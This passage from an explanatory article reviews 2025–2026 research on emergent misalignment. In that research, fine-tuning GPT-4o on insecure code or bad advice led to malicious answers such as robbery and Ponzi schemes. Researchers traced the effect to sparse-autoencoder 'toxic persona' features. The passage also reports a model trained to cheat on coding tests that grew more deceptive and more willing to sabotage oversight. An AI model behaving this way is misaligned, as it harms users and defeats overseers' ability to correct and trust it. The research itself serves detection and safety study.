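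Other measurements may not need such specific knowledge. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues (not the team that studied brackets) of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. During training, the paths that tokens took through the experts became more similar across different texts, and this similarity had a correlation above 0.97 with performance on later tests. The model is far closer to a real language model than one trained on modular addition, but a high correlation during a run isn't enough by itself to predict when a future jump will happen.

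### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment". Here, "emergent" refers to a surprising generalisation from narrow training, which is not necessarily connected to model size.

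Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find the cause, this OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misconduct, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misconduct, and subtracted the most effective directions from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether the misconduct stopped. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which the team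 called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm.

The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character is an easy way to fit the new training data because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also makes that character's other habits more likely. On this account, the effect is so broad because fine-tuning changes a few components that many behaviours share.

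The features predict whether a model will misbehave better than they predict the type of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. The team thinks a circuit-level explanation of how the features interact may be necessary.

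### Whether the persona features gave warning

Among the fine-tuned models the team examined, the increase in the toxic-persona feature's activation perfectly separated those that misbehaved from those that didn't. In tests that mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the misconduct score was still 0%. Misconduct appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

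In another case, a model that the team had trained to cheat on programming problems scored 0% on the main misconduct test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active. In other tests, the model was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. This is better evidence that the feature can provide a useful warning, because its activity indicated a problem that the main test had missed in the same model.

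The result with 5% bad data is harder to interpret. The warning appeared in a separate model trained on less bad data than the one that misbehaved, not earlier in a single training run. If the model trained on 5% bad data never misbehaves, the feature predicted what more bad data would do but was a false alarm about that model. Alternatively, the model may misbehave too rarely or too mildly for the test to detect. The team used a strict grader with a cut-off, which can hide gradual change, as exact-match scores do in arithmetic.

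The team also found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They tried to reduce this dependence by comparing activity on the training data, without the prompts that reveal misconduct. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity increased most. A person reading descriptions of those 100 might have become suspicious, but the team still needed examples of the misconduct to test which features caused it. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misconduct was already known and the fine-tuning was brief.

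An auditor might also get warning from the training data by noticing that 5% of it was bad. After training that rewarded bad advice, some of OpenAI's reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which an auditor could read without a sparse autoencoder. The team didn't measure how much the features would add for someone who already had the training data and the written reasoning.

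Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found similar features in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around a model's safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adding a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results make it more likely that such features cause the misconduct in models generally. Forecasting misconduct from the features would require choosing them and an alarm level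 before fine-tuning a new model, then checking whether the alarm was right.
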